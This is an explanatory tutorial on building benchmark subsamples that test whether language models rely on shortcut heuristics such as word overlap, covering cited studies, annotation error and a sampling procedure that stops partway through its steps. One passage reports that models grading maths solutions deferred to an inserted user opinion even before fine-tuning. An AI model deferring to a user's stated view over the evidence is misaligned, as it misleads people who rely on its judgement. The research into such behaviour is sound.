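# Subsampling benchmarks to test whether language models generalise beyond the shortcuts seen in training

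## What the method tests and why examples are selected

Shortcut learning is a trained model's tendency to rely on an input feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Researchers can study it by taking an existing benchmark, a collection of texts with correct labels, and selecting training and test examples so that a simple rule predicts the label in the training split but fails in the test split. A model that has learned the task should do about equally well on both splits, while one that has learned the simple rule will do worse on the test split. The same method can test remedies for shortcut learning and, with some extra care, show whether a remedy works against shortcuts its designers did not anticipate.

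The standard case comes from natural language inference, where a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, or implies that it is true. "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer". "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", although they contain the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the pairs in the training data of MNLI, a large inference benchmark, in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The label was "entailment" for 2,158 of these pairs and something else for 261, so a model could ignore the meaning, answer "entailment" whenever the words match, and be right on 89% of them.

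They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on MNLI, which means they trained the general-purpose model further on labelled examples of that one task. BERT was nearly always right on new pairs where matching words went with entailment, but its accuracy was 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer.

### Terms and the four cells

The core feature is the property of the input that the task is meant to depend on, here whether the premise entails the hypothesis. A heuristic is a simple rule that predicts the label from some other property, such as word overlap or the genre of the text. It is a shortcut if it works on the training data but fails on data without the correlation it relies on, so whether a heuristic is a shortcut depends on the data as well as the rule. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering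 LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, distinguish core from spurious features by what happens when the data shift. The core feature fully determines the label both in training and after the shift, whereas the link between a spurious feature and the label may change.

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same distribution as the training set. Du, He and colleagues (2022) write this as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), for inputs X and labels Y, in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. In an out-of-distribution test, the two distributions differ. The difference can come from a new topic, decade or language, but a test of shortcuts should ideally change only how the heuristic's feature relates to the labels. If S is the value of that feature, P(S | Y) should change between training and test, while the label proportions and the relation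 between the labels and the relevant content stay the same.

Take a benchmark of 10,000 sentence pairs, half of them labelled "entailment". The heuristic predicts "entailment" when word overlap is high and "non-entailment" when it is low. Two labels and two heuristic values give four cells:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 3,000 (aligned) | 2,000 (conflicting) |
| Non-entailment | 2,000 (conflicting) | 3,000 (aligned) |

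The heuristic gives the right label on aligned examples and the wrong label on conflicting examples. It scores 60% over the whole benchmark, so a model gains little by relying on it. The researcher can raise that score to 90% by training on all 6,000 aligned examples but only about 667 of the conflicting ones. This new link between overlap and label is an induced correlation, because the researcher created it by selecting examples. The natural measure of a model's reliance on the heuristic is the shortcut gap, which is its accuracy on aligned examples minus its accuracy on conflicting examples. A model that only followed the heuristic would have a gap of 100 points.

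### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot settle the matter

Suppose the training set contained only the 6,000 aligned examples. The rules "answer by entailment" and "answer by overlap" would both fit it perfectly and score 100% on any further examples of the same kind, so a researcher could not use an in-distribution test to determine which rule the model had learned.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors with about the same expected error on the training distribution. If those predictors behave differently on other data, the pipeline has no mechanism for selecting the ones that perform well there, and incidental choices such as the random seed determine which one it returns.

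This happens with ordinary data too. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. In-distribution accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. On the subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The runs seem to have reached different solutions rather than noisy versions of the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work which found that the runs that generalised and the runs that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of parameter settings with worse settings between them.

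D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best in-distribution predictor has to use information from the shortcut. Their example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The distinction matters for selected training sets because most of them keep some examples that the heuristic gets wrong. In principle, a model that identified entailment perfectly would score 100% where the heuristic scores 90%, and would not need overlap. Real models identify entailment imperfectly, so using the shortcut improves their accuracy.

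How much a shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution follows from Bayes' rule. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, fine-tuned models to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, using training data in which 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men. Let S be gender and let Y be 1 for paralegals and 0 for attorneys. If gender and job description are independent given the label, the best predictor multiplies the odds supported by the job description by P(S | Y = 1) / P(S | Y = 0). If the description favours "paralegal" by 4 to 1, the probability is 80%. If the person is a man, the factor is 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19, so the odds become 4 to 19 and the probability falls to 17%. When the man is in fact a paralegal, this prediction is wrong even though the description favoured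 the right answer, yet it is still the best prediction for the training distribution.

So the test needs enough conflicting examples to score separately. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran a minimal version of this experiment, without fine-tuning. They put 16 labelled examples into a prompt, chosen so that two features fitted the labels equally well, and then tested on 1,200 examples where the two features disagreed. On inference pairs, the original GPT-3 model tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions used entailment. Both models were given the same kind of ambiguous examples, so their preferences came from earlier training.

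### Selecting, inserting and generating

Two datasets from the late 2010s established the main ways of building such a test. In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. By 2017 it was clear that many systems hardly used the image and tended to say "white" when asked for a colour. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) pooled the training and validation data of an existing benchmark, grouped the questions by opening words and correct answer ("What color is the", "white"), and assigned each whole group to either training or test. A widely used model of the time scored 55.86% on the first version of the original benchmark but 26.88% on the re-split version, called VQA-CP for "changing priors", which had the same kinds of images and questions. The usual training answer is wrong in the test by design, so a designer who knows this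 can build a remedy that exploits it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) left the MNLI training data alone and replaced the test with a new set, HANS. They wrote ten sentence templates for each of three related heuristics, half supporting the heuristic and half contradicting it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Four models of different designs all scored well on MNLI but mostly below 10% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail, with chance at 50%.

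In the taxonomy of Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a researcher who splits a natural corpus controls how it is split but not the data itself, while a researcher who generates all the data controls both. HANS falls between the two because it pairs natural training data with a generated test. Its nouns and verbs were chosen to make sense in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis merely for being absurd.

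A third option, and the easiest, is to insert a cue. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, added the word "honestly" to restaurant and business reviews with a probability that rose from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star ones, then reversed the scale in what they called an anti-test set. BERT's accuracy was 63.4% on the ordinary test and 36.4% on the reversed one. Insertion lets researchers set the correlation to any strength without discarding examples, and use the same text with and without the cue. The drawback is that the cue is artificial, so it may be easier to pick up or remove than the correlations that arise when people write and label text.

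Zhou and colleagues also had a language model rewrite reviews in a formal or casual register, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. This introduces subtler features, but the rewriting may also change the content that the label depends on, so they had to check the quality of the modified data separately.

Selection avoids these problems. Every example is an original benchmark text with its original label, and the feature behind the heuristic varies as it does in real writing. The first drawback of selection is that it leaves less data. The size of the dataset is limited by the smallest cell it needs, which is often tiny. In the biographies that Matton and colleagues used, the original training split had 13,064 male and 8,105 female attorneys, but 973 female paralegals and only 173 male ones. A set of paralegals with equal numbers of men and women could therefore hold at most 346 people,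 and they wanted 1,100 per class. They made up the shortfall with biographies in which a language model had changed the gender. They kept the number of edited texts equal in the two occupations, presumably so that traces of editing would not become a cue. Small cells will often make this mix of selection and generation necessary.

A problem that is harder to see is that selecting examples by one feature also selects for other features that tend to occur with it. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). If those 261 pairs were used as a conflicting test set, about half would test whether the model had noticed the negation. A model could do tolerably well by adding a shortcut based on negation to the overlap heuristic.

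### Four questions

"Robust to shortcuts" can mean several things, and papers often run together four questions that need different experiments.

Testing whether a model follows a known shortcut requires a training set with the correlation, a test set that breaks it, and some idea of how the model behaved before training. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports such a test on models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. After training on multiple-choice questions with 75% of the correct answers at option C, about 70% of the models' wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for the original model. Experiments by Matton and colleagues show why the comparison with the original model matters. They measured how well models ranked examples when the test reversed the training correlation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the biographies, the score fell from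 0.762 before fine-tuning to 0.271 after it, so the training data had taught the shortcut. They also had models grade mathematical solutions followed by an inserted opinion, such as a sentence saying that the user thinks the solution is correct. The score after fine-tuning was even lower, at 0.062, but it had been only 0.113 before because the models already deferred to the user.

The method can test whether a remedy, meaning any training or inference method meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, stops a model from following that shortcut. Matton and colleagues rewrite each test input with every possible value of the shortcut feature and average the model's predictions. This raised the biography score from 0.271 back to 0.930, close to the 0.938 of models trained on balanced data, but it requires knowing what the shortcut is. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, instead discard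 the weaker components of the weight changes made by fine-tuning. They report a gap up to five times smaller on CivilComments, a benchmark of online comments, while losing less than two points of accuracy. Success with either remedy applies only to the shortcut tested, and the model may still follow others.

Shortcuts carry over to new values of the same feature, so a remedy needs to cover those values too. Zhou and colleagues trained BERT on reviews that opened by naming a country or a city, with countries more common at high ratings, and tested it with countries and cities that had not occurred in training. Accuracy still dropped from 65.0% to 38.1% when they reversed the correlation. A remedy that dealt only with the names in the training data would not prevent this drop. Lamb and colleagues tested whether a remedy covers new values, using a method that trains models to obey instructions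 about which features to use or ignore. They trained on examples from three MNLI genres (government, fiction and travel) and tested on examples from three others. When told to ignore genre or attend to the inference relation, the models kept an accuracy above 80% on the unfamiliar genres.

In practice, researchers often need to know whether a remedy for one heuristic also works against another, because, as *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, nobody generally knows in advance what form a spurious correlation will take. Early evidence was discouraging. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) describes a remedy that first fits a deliberately biased model and then trains the main model on what the biased one leaves unexplained. The remedy helped considerably on HANS when the biased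 model used word overlap, but it helped less when the biased model saw only the hypothesis and so could not represent overlap.

Lamb and colleagues got a better result on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. They trained on six kinds of bias, tested on three more, and found similar accuracy on both. But they told the model which feature to ignore, both in training and at test time, so someone has to know about the bias before the model can ignore it. A heuristic is strictly held out only if the remedy involves neither training on it nor naming it in the instructions.

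## Choosing the benchmark and the heuristics

The researcher needs a benchmark with reliable labels and a heuristic that a model could learn from the benchmark instead of the task. A heuristic is suitable if the researcher can compute its value for every example, all four cells contain examples, the heuristic does not determine the true label, and the model can detect it. The researcher can check the first two conditions by counting. Whether the heuristic determines the label is a judgement about the task, and only an experiment can show whether the model detects it.

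### What the benchmark and the heuristic must satisfy

Popular benchmarks have flaws that can interfere with the test. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found 47% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, on the open web. Models scored higher on items that appeared online. A model that memorised an answer in pre-training can give it without using a shortcut, so it may seem to resist the shortcut when it is only recalling the answer.

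"Word overlap" sounds like a single heuristic, but it needs an exact definition, and the definition changes what it predicts. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, an automated method for finding shortcuts, applied three versions to MNLI pairs divided equally between its original labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction):

| Rule for high overlap | Share of entailment pairs it covers | Share of covered pairs that are entailments |
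|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | 88.5% | 39% |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | 38.7% | 54% |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words in the pair | 26.2% | 56% |

Always answering "entailment" would be right for 33% of the pairs. Answering it only when the premise and hypothesis share more than two words does little better, because about three quarters of all pairs meet that condition. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) called overlap high if more than 80% of the hypothesis's words were in the premise and low if fewer than 20% were. These thresholds separate the two groups clearly, but the pairs in between count as neither high nor low and drop out of the benchmark.

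A strict definition can also leave a cell nearly empty. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and found 1,274 labelled "entailment" and 72 that were not. With so few conflicting examples, the researcher would need a looser definition or a different heuristic.

A heuristic that fully determined the label would leave two cells empty, and it would be the task rather than a shortcut. Features that belong to the task but only partly determine the label are harder to spot. For example, the word "excellent" predicts a positive review because it expresses the opinion that the label records. Ravuru and Srivastava try to exclude such features by rejecting any rule that covers more than 90% of the examples with a given label. On film reviews from IMDB, ten rules passed this filter, and all of them consisted of opinion words such as "excellent"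 and "worst". Each rule covered less than half of the reviews with its label, so the threshold could not exclude them, and somebody who understands the task has to read the rules.

Finally, a correlation in the data is harmless if the model cannot detect the feature. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) illustrates this with a purpose-built image benchmark of animals and plants from Asia and Europe. A simple classifier using a pre-trained model's representations could tell animals from plants but did no better than chance at telling the regions apart, so region was not a usable shortcut.

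They also proposed a measure of how much a correlation matters to a particular model. It compares a normally trained model with one trained so that small groups count for more, on the group of test examples that is hardest for the models:

K = log [P(labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels | inputs, normal model)]

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, scored 2.39 and CivilComments 1.00, but MNLI scored −0.15. So the existing correlation in MNLI is not a major source of difficulty for BERT, the model used for text. Strengthening the correlations in two image benchmarks raised K, and selecting MNLI examples to strengthen its correlation would presumably do the same.

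### Obtaining the heuristic's values

Written rules are the easiest source of heuristics to use. They give the same answer every time and need almost no compute to run on a whole benchmark, but they do not always measure what their names suggest. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model write rules as lines of Python, and a second model check each one against its description. One of the surviving IMDB rules is supposed to find "favorite" in a negative context, yet it predicts positive reviews. The code looks for the letters "no" anywhere in the text, so "know" and "another" count as negations. Another rule, described as finding contradictory absolute terms in the premise and hypothesis, applies when exactly one of the sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". Both rules could still serve as heuristics, but a researcher who reported them under their names would misdescribe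 the experiment.

Rules also miss much of what models can learn, such as literary style, which is hard to write a rule for. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the link between ratings and the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, BERT's accuracy on business reviews fell by 27 points, as much as when they reversed the link between ratings and the single word "honestly".

Metadata can supply some of these broader features. MNLI records the genre each premise came from, and Lamb and colleagues used genre as the heuristic in a subsampled version of the benchmark. Every example has a genre label, which does not depend on anyone's reading of the text. But the model receives only the text, and a single sentence may not show whether it came from a travel guide or a government report. The researcher should therefore check that a classifier can recover the genre from the sentences.

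Human tags can cover features that neither rules nor metadata capture, but they are expensive. CivilComments has tags for eight demographic identities mentioned in the comments, while the automatically written rules of Ravuru and Srivastava contained words for six of them, missing "male" and "female". People also make mistakes. Balepur and colleagues avoided crowdworkers because earlier research had found that they disagreed with experts on 25% of judgements about the quality of exam questions.

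A language model can annotate a large benchmark quickly, but it is a poor substitute for a program where a program can check the feature exactly. Ravuru and Srivastava compared three models with exact programs on ten simple text features. The best model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the programs 93.9% of the time, and the other two agreed 86.4% and 79.3% of the time. Agreement was lowest on conditions that combined two checks or involved a negation, at 84.8% for the best model and 58.2% for the worst.

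Agreement was lower on a question that requires judgement. Balepur and colleagues asked 23 models whether the answer options in multiple-choice items let a solver guess the answer without understanding the question. GPT-5 did best, matching the human label 82% of the time, while always answering "no" would have matched it 64% of the time. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the researcher still needs to measure the error rate on a sample of the chosen benchmark.

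### What annotation errors do to the correlation

Lamb and colleagues define the predictivity of a heuristic value s as P(Y = y_s | S = s), where y_s is the label that s points to. If an annotator supplies S, the researcher controls the predictivity of the annotated value, but annotation errors can make this differ from the predictivity of the real value of S, which is what the model learns from.

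Suppose high and low overlap are equally common within each label, and the annotator gets 5% of the values wrong regardless of the label or the true value. The researcher keeps only the examples whose annotated value agrees with the label, which makes the nominal predictivity 100%. Of the entailment pairs that remain, 95% really have high overlap. So do 5% of the non-entailment pairs, because the annotator wrongly marked them as low. If the two labels are equally common, the true predictivity of high overlap is

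0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%.

By the same reasoning, a nominal 90% is really 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%.

The errors also affect the test. A model that always followed overlap would score 95% on the examples annotated as aligned and 5% on those annotated as conflicting, so its shortcut gap would be 90 points instead of 100. In the benchmark of 10,000 pairs, aligned examples are more common, so contamination of the conflicting set is somewhat worse. The annotator would mislabel 300 of the 6,000 aligned pairs as conflicting, and these would make up 7% of that set, alongside 3,800 pairs that do conflict.

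Rare features are much more sensitive to false positives because the relative error grows with f/θ, the false positive rate divided by the feature's true frequency (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, 2026). If 200 of the 10,000 pairs contain some unusual phrase and the annotator again errs 5% of the time, it will flag 190 of them along with 490 pairs that lack the phrase, so only 28% of the flagged pairs contain it. A standard correction can recover the true total of 200 from the known error rates, but it cannot identify which pairs are mislabelled, and selection depends on each pair's label.

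These calculations assume that errors are unrelated to the label, which is optimistic. A language model may be more inclined to call the overlap between two sentences high when one follows from the other. Suppose 10% of entailment pairs have the wrong value and no other pairs do. The annotator is still right 95% of the time. But after selection for a nominal 100%, high overlap predicts entailment perfectly, while low overlap predicts non-entailment only 91% of the time.

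Social scientists who use models to label data face the same problem. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) reports that ignoring annotation errors can bias later analysis even when accuracy is above 90%. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that each model has its own pattern of errors, so changing the annotator can change the result. Comparing the annotator's output with hand-checked values separately for each label is therefore useful, because overall accuracy can hide differences in error rates between them.

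### Finding heuristics automatically

Researchers who rely on published shortcuts will keep testing the same few. Earlier attempts to find more shortcuts still needed human judgement. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) trains a classifier, extracts the words it associates most strongly with each label, and has people mark some of them as genuine or spurious. A second classifier then extends those judgements to the remaining words.

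UNMASK automates the whole search. GPT-4o reads small batches of unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that tests for it. On MNLI it produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after removing duplicates and faulty code. Ravuru and Srivastava tested these for association with each label on one part of a 5,000-pair sample, then again on the rest. They grouped patterns that tended to apply together and kept the ten that scored best on a mix of strength, coverage and precision. The ten included three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.

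A model may not use every pattern in the data, so the second half of the method edits examples to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label. The method counts a pattern as one the model uses if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by at least three points on average and the drop is statistically significant. BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pre-training, used six. Removing overlap lowered BERT's probability for entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on the rule.

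Those effects may be overestimated. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited inference pairs and judged, on a strict count, that five no longer clearly had their original label, usually because they had moved closer to "neutral". If 10% of the edited entailment pairs became neutral, a perfect model's average probability for entailment would fall by about 10 percentage points, even though it used no shortcut. The edits also removed several overlapping features at once, so the effect of each feature alone could be smaller.

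The negative results need care too. The rule with the strongest association, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. But they had only 27 usable pairs for this rule and, by their own estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average fall was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for ordinary negation, which passed, so the models may well use both rules.

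On film reviews, BERT used none of the opinion-word rules that the method could test, but it may still rely on opinion words. An edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive must leave or add other signs of approval, and BERT can use those instead. On CivilComments, the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which the method classed as a spurious cue for toxicity. Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so a model that learned to ignore them would be worse at the task.

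UNMASK is still a good way to list candidates, and each one comes with a rule that the researcher can use to fill the four cells. A full MNLI run costs less than ten dollars. However, UNMASK cannot find features that a simple rule cannot describe, such as topic or style. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* instead looks for a factor inside the model that was unrelated to the task in pre-training. Because the correlation is new in fine-tuning, it should produce an unusually large learning signal. This method could reveal shortcuts nobody has described, but a factor without a readable definition is harder to use for selecting examples.

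### Features to ignore and features to use

The trouble with insults is an example of a wider problem. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers call a feature "spurious" for two different reasons. The feature may have nothing to do with the label, like the name of a film's director in a review, or it may affect the label in a way that depends on the rest of the text, like the word "not".

They separate these cases with two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity concerns examples that have the feature x and the label y, and is the chance that the label would change if the feature did:

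PN = P(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y)

Here Y(X ≠ x) is the label the example would have with a different value of the feature. The probability of sufficiency concerns examples with neither the feature nor the label, and is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label:

PS = P(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y)

Both are averages over the contexts in which the feature occurs. A feature with low sufficiency is spurious in their sense, because it cannot determine the label alone, but it may still be necessary. For example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradict each other only because of the "not", although many sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

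To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 sampled examples and then labelled the results themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks they added to some hypotheses. The sample is too small to show that negation matters more than overlap, but it clearly shows that both matter more than the exclamation marks.

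A model should therefore give the same answer with or without the exclamation marks. If it also ignored "not", it would get many examples wrong. For negation or overlap, the researcher wants a model that combines the feature with the rest of the text and answers correctly in all four cells.

Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels within each group of MNLI examples, so that the feature didn't predict the label, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. For punctuation, the choice of training group made little difference. For overlap, a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. The training data contained no correlation between overlap and label for the model to learn, but the two groups require different knowledge. High-overlap entailments often depend on synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while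 low-overlap ones may require facts about the world, such as that northern Canada is cold.

So a model can have a shortcut gap on overlap without having learned the shortcut. To find out how much of the gap comes from the induced correlation, the researcher needs a control model trained in the same way on a subsample of the same size in which overlap and label are independent.

The distinction also affects which remedies make sense. When Joshi and colleagues progressively erased overlap from the model's internal representations, accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments dropped sharply, but erasing punctuation did little harm. Erasure could therefore look excellent on a punctuation shortcut and still damage the model on overlap, so a set of heuristics should include both types.

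*Competency Problems* (2021) takes a stricter view. For complex language tasks, it treats every correlation between a single feature and the label as spurious, so p(y | x) should be the same for all labels y, for every feature x. Joshi and colleagues object that this need not hold for a feature that affects the label. One of their artificial tasks helps show where the two positions are compatible. The label is 1 if either the first two symbols of a sequence match or the symbol 2 is present, but not both. If the first two symbols match half the time, independently of whether 2 is present, then the presence of 2 doesn't predict the label by itself, but removing it always changes the label. Balanced data can therefore make a feature uninformative on its own, as *Competency Problems* requires, even though the model still has to use it.

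Results from Joshi and colleagues also support drawing the test examples from the same benchmark as the training examples. On non-entailment pairs with high overlap, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS but 93.6% on pairs from MNLI. BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, and a model may fail on those because they are unfamiliar, not only because it relies on overlap.

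### Whether the model prefers the heuristic

Even a heuristic that passes all these checks may have little influence on the model. A 2026 experiment on "feature strength" tested this using 37 two-valued features, including Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false claims. A language model wrote passages that combined the values of two features, and another checked them. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on two of the four combinations. For example, they labelled Spanish code X and English prose Y, so language and content predicted the label equally well. On the other two combinations, Spanish prose and English code, the two features predicted different labels, so the model's answers showed which feature it had learned.

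Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 allowed all four combinations. Training on each pair with the correlation running in both directions gave 1,326 contests. The researchers scored a contest by D(A, B), the average log-odds with which the model followed A over B on the two unseen combinations. Log-odds of 3 correspond to odds of about 20 to 1. They found that a single strength s for each feature predicted the results well:

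D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings gives the expected outcome of a game. When the researchers estimated the strengths without a given pair and then predicted that pair's winner, they were right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

Features that are conspicuous throughout a passage, such as its language or the use of digits in place of letters, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. When emotional tone competed with lying, the model classified by tone, even for a passage in which every sentence was an absurd falsehood.

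The choice of heuristic matters because the model may learn either the heuristic or the core feature, depending on which is stronger. If the core feature is stronger, the model will learn the task even when the heuristic predicts the training labels perfectly. The shortcut gap will then be small with or without a remedy, so the test will not show whether the remedy works. This would probably happen if the task were to tell Spanish from English and the heuristic were whether a claim is false.

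A different difficulty with an overwhelmingly strong heuristic is that a remedy could fail against it and still be useful against ordinary ones. The researchers added a third combination to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature, to show the model which feature was intended. The model then got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases, but it failed consistently once the difference in strength between the features exceeded about 12.7. The added examples hardly reduced its reliance on digit-for-letter spelling.

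The prompt also affects which feature the model uses. The main experiment asked the model only to sort passages into X and Y. When the prompt named one of the features as the basis for the classification, the fine-tuned model shifted towards that feature in the large majority of cases, although probe results barely changed. A benchmark prompt that asks whether one sentence entails another also names the core feature, so it may weaken a heuristic that the model would prefer under a neutral prompt. The researcher should use the same wording for every model compared.

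Strength also varies with the model and the data. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, the safety-related features were all stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmfulness. For some pairs, which feature the model learned depended on the direction of the correlation. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but it learned confidence when the researchers swapped the moods. When two features were roughly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost everything.

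An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and the researchers did not review its code in detail. They were most worried about the generated passages, which they had only spot-checked. They thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct.

None of the 37 features was entailment or word overlap, so the published ratings don't show which of the two a model would rely on in the benchmark of 10,000 pairs. The researcher can test this separately by training a model on some of the 6,000 aligned pairs and testing it on the 4,000 conflicting ones. If the model mostly answers by entailment, overlap is too weak a heuristic for it.

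## Selecting training examples to reach a chosen correlation

Once every example has a label and a heuristic value, the researcher can create a correlation between the two by choosing how many examples to take from each combination of label and heuristic value. The combination that runs out first limits the size of the training set. The control training set has to be the same size and come from the same pool.

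### Predictivity, prevalence and label balance

The predictivity of high overlap, P(Y = y_s | S = s), is the share of high-overlap pairs that are entailments. Prevalence is the share of examples to which the heuristic applies, here the share with high overlap. Label balance is the share of examples with each label.

With two labels and two heuristic values, these three numbers fix all four cells. Let ρ be the predictivity of high overlap, r its prevalence, and π the share of pairs labelled "entailment":

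| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | rρ | π − rρ |
| Non-entailment | r(1 − ρ) | 1 − π − r(1 − ρ) |

The four proportions sum to 1, so only three can vary freely. None can be negative, which rules out some combinations. For example, if 20% of the pairs are entailments, high overlap cannot have both a prevalence of 50% and a predictivity of 90%, because at least 45% of the pairs would have to be entailments.

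When π and r are both one half, low overlap also has predictivity ρ, and the heuristic is right on a share ρ of all examples. Otherwise, a single predictivity figure can be misleading. For example, Joshi and colleagues added two exclamation marks to 25% of MNLI hypotheses and made 90% of the marked pairs neutral. If a third of all pairs are neutral, only 14% of the unmarked pairs are, so the absence of the marks is evidence against the neutral label.

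A rare heuristic can still have a large effect. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted actors' names into film reviews at a frequency of 5%, linking Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. The names matched the label every time in one half of the training data and 85% of the time in the other. A simple classifier on top of a frozen language model correctly labelled 87% of test reviews when the inserted name agreed with the label and 57% when it disagreed.

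The level of predictivity that means "no correlation" depends on how common each label is. Lamb and colleagues set it to 1/N for N labels, which is right when the labels are equally common. In general, it is the overall share of the label y_s. If 80% of a benchmark's pairs were entailments, a shortcut with a predictivity of 80% for entailment would be uncorrelated with that label.

Some papers specify P(S | Y) instead, the share of each label's examples that have a given heuristic value. Matton and colleagues did this for gender and occupation. The two conventions give the same numbers when the labels and the heuristic are both balanced, but they can differ a lot otherwise. Suppose 90% of entailments and 10% of non-entailments have high overlap, but only 20% of all pairs are entailments. High overlap then has a predictivity of 69% and low overlap 97%, rather than 90% for both.

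The label balance and the prevalence of the correlated feature should be the same in training and test. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, set out this design for a classifier that predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles (Y), with gender as the correlated feature (S). They chose P(Y = 1 | S = 1) separately for training and test, kept P(Y) and P(S) fixed, and sampled without replacement or changing any labels. If the share of New Yorkers had also changed, a fall in accuracy could have come from that change instead of the new relation between gender and city.

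The size of the training set should stay fixed as well. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the same idea to clinical notes from two institutions, where the institution can predict whether a note documents drug abuse. Every setting has 2,000 training notes and 500 test notes, with no note repeated. The paper measures correlation as the ratio P(Y = 1 | S = 1) / P(Y = 1 | S = 0). With balanced labels and a balanced heuristic, this ratio equals ρ/(1 − ρ), so a predictivity of 90% corresponds to a ratio of 9. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) tests many combinations of training and test ratios while holding each source's share constant.

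### The sampling procedure

The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the heuristic's value for every item and count the items in each cell.
2. Set aside a fixed share of each cell at random for testing.
3. Choose a target proportion q for each cell, once for the correlated arm and once for the control arm.
4. Divide the number of items left in each cell by its q. The smallest result is the largest sample that those proportions allow, or N_max = min(n/q) over all cells with q above zero.
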